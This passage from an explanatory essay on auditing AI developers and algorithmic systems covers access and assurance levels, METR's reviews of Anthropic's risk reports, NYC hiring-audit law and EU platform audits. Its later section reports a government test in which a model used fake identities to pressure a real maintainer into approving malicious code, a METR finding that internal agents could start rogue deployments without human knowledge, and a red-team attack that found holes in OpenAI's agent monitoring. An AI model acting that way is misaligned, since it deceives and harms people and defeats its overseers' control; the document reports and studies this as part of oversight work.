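Proofs could also cover training, which an auditor would have to check to rule out a deliberately planted backdoor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, by timing individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the times. These estimates are useful for planning, but they are still a long way from a proof of a frontier model's complete training.

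Even a perfect proof shows only which model produced which answer. It can't show that the auditor asked good questions or that the committed model is safe.

### Grading access by depth

Audit reports often describe access in vague terms, and so do the rules. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities and match one to each phrase. (Their levels grade what the evaluator can see, whereas AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence the conclusions deserve.)

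| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, possibly to versions without refusals or filters | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and yes-or-no statements about internal results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Output probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as internal test methods and the measured performance of filters | Significant jumps in capability |
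| AL3, "more innovative" | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and controlled searches of training data | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

AL2 gives auditors more access than the label "grey-box" suggests, because it includes fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues class as white-box. It is an attractive compromise because fine-tuning was the test that most clearly exposed knowledge a model appeared to have lost, and a developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface without releasing the weights.

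The scheme is based on published work and discussions with experts, and nobody has yet measured whether auditors at one level catch more than those at another in real audits. The researchers also matched the levels to the code's wording using their own interpretation. That interpretation is generous to developers, since a company could give black-box access with minimal information and call it best practice.

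The short definitions leave out time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate part of access. They write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A developer could grant AL3 just four days before releasing the model, so an audit report should state how many working days the evaluators had alongside the access level.

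## What audits of frontier developers have found

A reassuring audit means little unless the reader knows how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. They range from a short examination that relies on the company's honesty to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage leads AVERI, the non-profit that tested a Gemini model inside a secure enclave.

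### The four assurance levels

Suppose a developer states that its new model failed a test of bioweapons skills, and that it tested the version it then released. An auditor's options for checking that claim differ by level.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access and time | What the auditor could do about the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of what the company states | Queries and some non-public information, for a limited period | Read the test report, question the company and repeat a few tests |
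| 2 | Less, because several sources can be compared | Wider access to documents, staff and systems, for longer, covering the company's practices as well as its models | Check the logs and interview the engineers who ran the test |
| 3 | Little | Deep access that continues over time | Watch the company test each new version |
| 4 | Nothing that a deceptive company could fake | Continuous verification | Establish that the company has no hidden model and no second set of results |

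Level 4 would suit a treaty between countries that expect each other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1 and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. They chose level 1 because outside evaluators work for short periods with information the developer selects, and can verify little of it.

They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and the current state of the tools supports that judgment. Trials of cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves have so far covered only relatively small models, and nobody can yet prove how a developer trained a frontier model. Without such tools, an auditor has to rely on an employee to reveal that a company has forged its logs.

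METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of level 1 in practice. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. The answers may all have been true, but they came from the company METR was examining.

A year later, the pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 worked in much the same way. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

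### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes long reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reviews verify Anthropic's claims indirectly, since Anthropic gathers the evidence itself.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used its models. METR thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no".

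The sample size matters more than the miscount. If a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a colleague's job and all 20 say no, up to 14% of similar researchers might still say yes, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced anyone. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. PCAOB inspectors of financial audits also distinguish between whether the evidence supports a conclusion and whether the conclusion is correct.

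METR's updated review anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. But much of Anthropic's case relied on unpublished material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

#### Agreement for a different reason

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

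Anthropic's case has several layers. Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behavior, and safeguards would probably stop most of what remains. A simplified version of the argument multiplies three probabilities:

risk = *C* × *M* × *S*

*C* is the chance that a model could do catastrophic harm without being caught early, *M* is the chance that such a model would try, and *S* is the chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying invented values of 5%, 20% and 50% gives a risk of 0.5%.

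Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities (a small *C*) and less to alignment training and safeguards. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

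This disagreement is more serious than the shared word "low" suggests, because Anthropic's researchers are working to increase *C*. If *C* rises from 5% to 80% in the invented example and nothing else changes, the risk goes from 0.5% to 8%. If METR is right, Anthropic can't expect its risk to stay fairly low as its models improve, whereas a company whose risk was low because of good safeguards could.

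The review was clearly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, described their review as "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

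An outsider who only reads a company's account also can't find what the company has missed. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. The gap affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. An outsider would have needed to test the filters to find it.

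Five days before the review was published, Anthropic promised better access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments, and it also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The company had recently signed a White House accord that included a pledge to use outside evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work under the old terms, so their review does not test the new ones.

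### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had a narrower scope and much deeper access. It studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If each model helps to build the next, outsiders may have less and less time to examine one before a stronger one is in use inside the company.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

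METR worked from interviews and records. The records were measurements from the main stages of training, computing power figures, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

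#### How METR got to "twice as fast"

Part of the assessment compares how fast Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. In METR's main estimate, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which according to Brinsa covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

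Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, summarizing the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

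METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

The interviews and polls only modestly support that guess. One researcher said that AI assistance let people try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

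#### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where a redaction affected a finding. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

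Readers can check how much the index-based estimates change under different assumptions, but they can't run the benchmarks on Anthropic's unreleased models, which affect the result. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared, with no other change in pace. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

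Published estimates range from almost no acceleration to almost three times the old pace. METR settled on about twice the old pace, partly because of evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret, but it creates a problem for accountability, because the strongest evidence that AI is accelerating research is probably also the most useful to rivals. McCandlish's agreement with METR is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the headline finding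 supported the public position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

Anthropic also limited the assessment midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The public knows about the change, whereas in METR's spring pilot with four developers, a company could have left without anyone outside finding out. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

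The assessment ran for eleven weeks and used internal records and interviews, so it comes closer to level 2 than any of METR's earlier work at Anthropic. It falls short of that level because Anthropic could withdraw a question and METR mostly had to accept Anthropic's records as accurate.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The private material also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements from August with its internal ones. In the public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

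METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public version said "less than two", but METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. If 1.97 is right, the public wording was accurate but understated the speed-up, since few readers would have guessed that it was within 2% of two. Outsiders with only the public report could not have spotted this.

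Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the team.

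Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company thus changed its official position without conceding METR's point about July. The timing suggests that the assessment played a part, but Anthropic might have done so anyway, given how close its own private estimate had been.

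### OpenAI, the other developers and a government test

In its spring pilot, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. The evidence came from its own tests of the companies' best internal models and from information the companies provided.

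In its pilot, METR concluded that the agents of February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Because METR examined companies instead of single releases, it could cover models that the public has never used. But the published findings describe the industry as a whole and avoid conspicuous comparisons, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI was better or worse protected than Google. This makes the pilot more useful as a general warning than for holding any one company to account.

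In a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before July 21, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the version in use, but METR has not verified this.

Of these examinations, the attack on OpenAI's monitoring is most like the pollution readings in Gujarat. An attack either gets past the monitor or it doesn't, and a second team could repeat it after the patch, so the finding depends less on the examiner's judgment than an estimate of catastrophic risk does. It also covers much less, because a monitor that stops every known attack may fail against a new one, and a working monitor does not show that the agents are trustworthy.

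Government testers have also found problems, sometimes by accident. Bot Mutiny summarizes Anthropic's account of a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The person maintained a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

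The incident shows that the model carried out this kind of deception in at least one setting, which a review of documents could not have established. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and an agent may behave differently in a demanding test than in office work. The incident also raises a concern about the examiner, whose test affected someone who had not agreed to take part.

### Whether these examinations count as audits

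METR calls its work reviews, evaluations and assessments, and there is a good case that it would be wrong to call them audits. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is getting ahead of the science. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She was writing for herself, not METR, but she knows the work well.

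Her objection applies to the October review. Anthropic rated a risk "low", and METR agreed with the rating but called the evidence far from adequate. There was no agreed rule for how much evidence would have been adequate, so the review rested on expert judgment. It was still useful, but another expert could read the same 186 pages and find them good enough, and nobody could show that either reader had made a mistake.

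The objection applies less well to the work on research acceleration. Anthropic had published a threshold, and METR judged the company's position against it, which is most of what an audit does. The weakness is that Anthropic wrote the standard itself, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not change the legal limit, even if it could bribe its auditor. Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since its previous report.

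An examination can be an audit even if the auditor has no right of access, as with a paired test of a hiring tool, but the lack of that right affects which questions get answered. Anthropic, for example, could drop the check on its computing power, and METR had no way to insist on it.

Some critics doubt that access granted by the company can ever be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need people more than documents, since a million files are as useless as none. He also thinks that auditors given a badge and a desk will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls such an arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both of Chiodo's points are sound, so the contact with staff that auditors need can also make it harder for them to stay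 independent. METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal numbers meant, and one of METR's team received a job offer while working among them.

The critics were partly right about redaction. Amodei had said in September that Anthropic would keep the right to remove sensitive or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Chiodo replied that a company that reserves such a right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That now looks too strong, because METR published the criticism of Anthropic's August wording. Edwards's prediction that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one" has been more accurate. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusions but withheld most of the best evidence for them, largely for commercial reasons.

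## What happens after an audit

METR could publicly criticize Anthropic's wording, but it could not make the company correct it. A finding changes a company's behavior only if other people act on it. First, somebody outside the company has to learn of the finding and understand it. Then a forum, in Bovens's sense, can question the company and impose consequences. Afterwards, somebody has to check the fix.

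| Stage | What has to happen | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | People outside the company learn of the finding | Auditors, journalists, regulators that require publication |
| An audience able to judge | Someone works out what the auditor tested and how bad the result is | Regulators, researchers, specialist reporters, buyers and insurers with technical staff |
| Demand for an answer | Someone the company can't ignore asks it to explain | Regulators, courts, legislators, shareholders, large customers |
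| Consequence | The company loses something, or expects to | Regulators and courts through fines and orders, buyers by canceling contracts, insurers by raising premiums, investors by selling shares |
| Later check | Someone repeats the test after the repair | The first auditor, a second auditor, a regulator |

Because a finding has to pass every stage, one weak stage can prevent most findings from leading to a repair. Suppose four stages each work 90% of the time and the fifth works 5% of the time. Then about 3% of findings lead to a verified repair, and making the four good stages perfect would raise that only to 5%. A law that requires more audits, or better ones, may achieve very little if the weak stage comes later.

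Buyers and investors can sometimes act without a regulator's order. Raji and colleagues give two examples from outside AI. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lets people look up crash-test results by make and model before they buy a car. Shares in the drug company SuperGen fell sharply after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that the company had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was. In both cases the result was easy to understand and came from a body that people trusted. An insurer also needs records of how often systems with bad audits go on to cause losses. Without them it can only guess how much a bad audit should add to the premium.

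### Gender Shades

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that classified people in photographs as male or female. The products were from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The researchers had only black-box access. They built their own set of photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone.

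In other face datasets of the time, as few as 5.4% of subjects were darker-skinned, which helps explain how such products could look accurate. If darker-skinned women make up 2% of a test set, a 35% error rate among them adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Buolamwini and Gebru released their findings in stages, much as computer security researchers do when they find a flaw. On December 19, 2017, they sent the paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii with the companies' names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on February 9, 2018, and the researchers presented them at a conference two weeks later. IBM released a new version of its product in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Megvii in 190.

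*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the error rate for the worst-served group minus the rate for the best-served group.

| Company | In *Gender Shades*? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
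| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |

In August 2018, all five products still did worst on darker-skinned women. But the three named companies had improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the named companies had a year earlier.

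The difference between the two groups may not be an effect of being named, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Better evidence of the audit's influence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The new versions also improved most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though that was where they had the most room to improve. Buolamwini worked on both studies, so the second was not a fully independent check of the first one's influence.

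Naming several competitors at once probably helped get a response. If IBM had fixed its product and Microsoft had not, Microsoft's customers could easily have compared the two. No regulator demanded an answer from any of the audited companies, so the pressure to respond came from the press and from competition among the three.

In the later check, Raji and Buolamwini also measured a 16.97% error rate for IBM's system on darker-skinned women. IBM had run its own copy of the test and reported 3.46%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident, while the researchers counted every answer. Both figures could be correct, but a customer whose software uses every answer would see an error rate closer to 16.97%.

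*Gender Shades* tested one task, and the repairs did not fix facial recognition in general. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on tasks that included judging whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST's regular tests had failed to measure such differences before *Gender Shades*. One repair also caused a new problem. To get more varied faces, IBM built a dataset from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr without knowing they would be used for facial recognition.

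The largest consequences came two years later, during the protests for racial equality of June 2020. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. By then civil rights groups, senators and Amazon shareholders had cited the audit in letters. The audit was only one cause, since the companies had kept selling to police for more than two years after it appeared, but it had given campaigners numbers to use when the protests began.

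### New York City's hiring audits

*Gender Shades* got results without legal force, whereas New York City's Local Law 144, which is legally binding, has so far produced few results that outsiders can see. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that the law's main rule bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Breaking the law can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

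The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same software, one may therefore need an audit while the other doesn't, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and people outside the company cannot easily check that decision.

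For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ in other parts of the job market.

Wright and colleagues do not accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that theirs fall outside the law, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which is an effect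 of the law but doesn't show whether the tools were biased.

#### Which audits employers publish

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audit reports that the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

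Selective publication is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose half of 100 audited tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish only one in ten of those audits but all of the others. Then 50 of the 55 published audits, or 91%, show a ratio of at least 0.8.

Employers have a clear reason to publish only favorable audits. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result breaks no city rule, but publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination under other laws. An employer that hides the audit avoids that risk, but could be fined up to $547,500 for a single violation that lasted all year. If it thinks the city has a 1% chance of imposing that fine, the expected penalty is about $5,500 a year, which is small compared with the cost of a discrimination suit.

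#### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software falls under the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure evasion.

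The city keeps no central collection of the audits. Some employers replaced last year's audit with this year's at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old one could no longer compare the two. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had preserved it properly.

Missing data about applicants may matter more than missing reports. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not give their sex, and the tool selected 30 of them. In the worst case, which is unlikely, all 30 were men and the 70 rejected were all women. The true selection rates would then be 130 out of 230 for men and 90 out of 270 for women, for a ratio of 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often move a tool from passing the four-fifths rule to failing it, and that in some audits readers couldn't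 tell how much data was missing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods, as long as it discloses the choice.

#### The state comptroller's review

Applicants have no right to sue under Local Law 144, so only the city can demand an answer. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city relied on complaints, but that 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible.

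The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comptroller rechecked the city's work much as the engineers in Gujarat rechecked the auditors' readings. The comptroller found a similar kind of leniency, although the department, unlike the auditors, had no client to please.

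The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over around the turn of the year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he stresses enforcing existing laws in his approach to AI. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises its clients to inventory their automated hiring tools.

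Better enforcement should produce more published audits. It will be less effective against employers who have decided the law doesn't cover them, because an inspector would first have to show how much weight their recruiters give to a score.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids several of New York's mistakes. Its audit requirement applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, so a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt. Each must have an independent audit every year and publish a report. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain in writing how it will follow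 them, or why it won't. The reports go to the Commission, which can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

The platforms still choose and pay the auditors, mostly large accounting firms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. All four platforms had the same legal duties, but the auditors checked compliance in quite different ways.

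| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system over the whole period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users it is reasonably certain are minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without publishing a figure | Accepted the age that users gave | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the Commission already had a case open |
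| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether a filter blocked forbidden keywords |

A twelve-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult under the test EY used for Facebook and Instagram. The filter KPMG tested could block an ad that mentions diabetes, but the test would not show whether TikTok was sending ads to people whose viewing habits suggest they have diabetes.

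TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube got positive ones based on claims without published statistics. If an auditor's candor about gaps in the evidence leads to a negative opinion, the platform has a reason to prefer a less candid auditor next year. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may contain better tests, which would make the audits more rigorous but wouldn't help outside readers judge them.

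The firms followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, in which an auditor inspects documents, interviews managers and watches a procedure at one moment. But a recommendation system can change the next day. The platform's description of its own system can also be wrong. In an earlier study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

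Solarova and colleagues want auditors to also use simulated users. An auditor could open several accounts that list different ages but watch the same videos, and compare the ads each receives. The auditor could also list a user's age as 25 but simulate the behavior of a 13-year-old, to test the weakness in relying on stated age. These tests would provide evidence of what the platform does rather than what its documents describe, but the platform might recognize the accounts, as Meta recognized the Japanese regulators' searches.

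None of this shows that an adverse opinion has led to a penalty. In the one clear connection between these four audits and enforcement, the Commission acted first and the auditor held back as a result. This is strange, because the public most needs an independent opinion when a case is open. A later penalty would also be hard to attribute to an audit, because the Commission collects its own evidence and can open a case without one. The audits' clearest product so far is a set of reports that outsiders can compare, from which readers have learned more about the auditors' methods than about the platforms.

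### Institutions for the weak stages

Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields ranging from nursing homes to organic food and proposed several institutions for AI auditing, each of which would help at a different stage.

One proposal is to publish all audit results, at least in summary, in a register open to the public or to people who pass a vetting process. In New York, such a register would have saved researchers hundreds of hours and kept old audits from disappearing. It would work far better if employers also had to register the tools, because a missing audit would be visible. Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether publishing results changes behavior. One study found that food businesses followed the rules better when inspectors' results became public. Another study, of restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions, found that grades were inflated and that inspectors had less time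 for serious hazards.

As a compromise, the PCAOB, which regulates financial auditors in the US, doesn't publish certain defects in an audit firm's work if the firm fixes them within 12 months of an inspection. This encourages firms to fix defects, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times before the public learns that the auditor did poor work.

An oversight board and a system of accreditation would mainly help the people who read audits. Most readers can't judge an audit's methods, but they can check whether the auditor has a recognized qualification and whether anyone could revoke it. The FDA can withdraw accreditation from a food-safety auditor who approved a supplier later linked to an outbreak. A board for AI could discipline auditors in the same way, forbid them to sell other services to the clients they audit, and settle questions of method. For example, it could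 have told EY whether a user's stated age is enough.

Training seems to help. Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. The evidence for compulsory state licenses is weaker, and several studies of accountants and dentists found no improvement in quality. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body, partly because licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. They also warn that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of thinking.

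#### Reports from people outside the company

Incident reporting would make it easier to demand an answer, since a regulator with 200 similar complaints has a reason to ask questions. It would also help auditors choose what to examine. In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' results at later inspections. But complaints are a biased sample. Residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods complain less about problems such as bad streets, so a regulator who only followed complaints could neglect the people with the worst service. Complaints also have to reach the right office, and in New York calls were misrouted. And job applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used it.

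Shared flaw disclosure addresses a related problem, that a warning may reach only one company when several have the same flaw. *Gender Shades* warned Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. Amazon and Kairos could learn of the results from news coverage, but 15 months after the original tests their products still had large errors for the same group. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers, including some who had worked on the safe-harbor proposal, argued for standard reports of flaws in general-purpose AI and a way to send them to every company that might be affected. The need is greater with language models because thousands of products can use the same model, and an attack on one model often works on others. Companies receiving a report would need time to fix the flaw before the details became public, and some would presumably leak the details.

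#### Access for the second look

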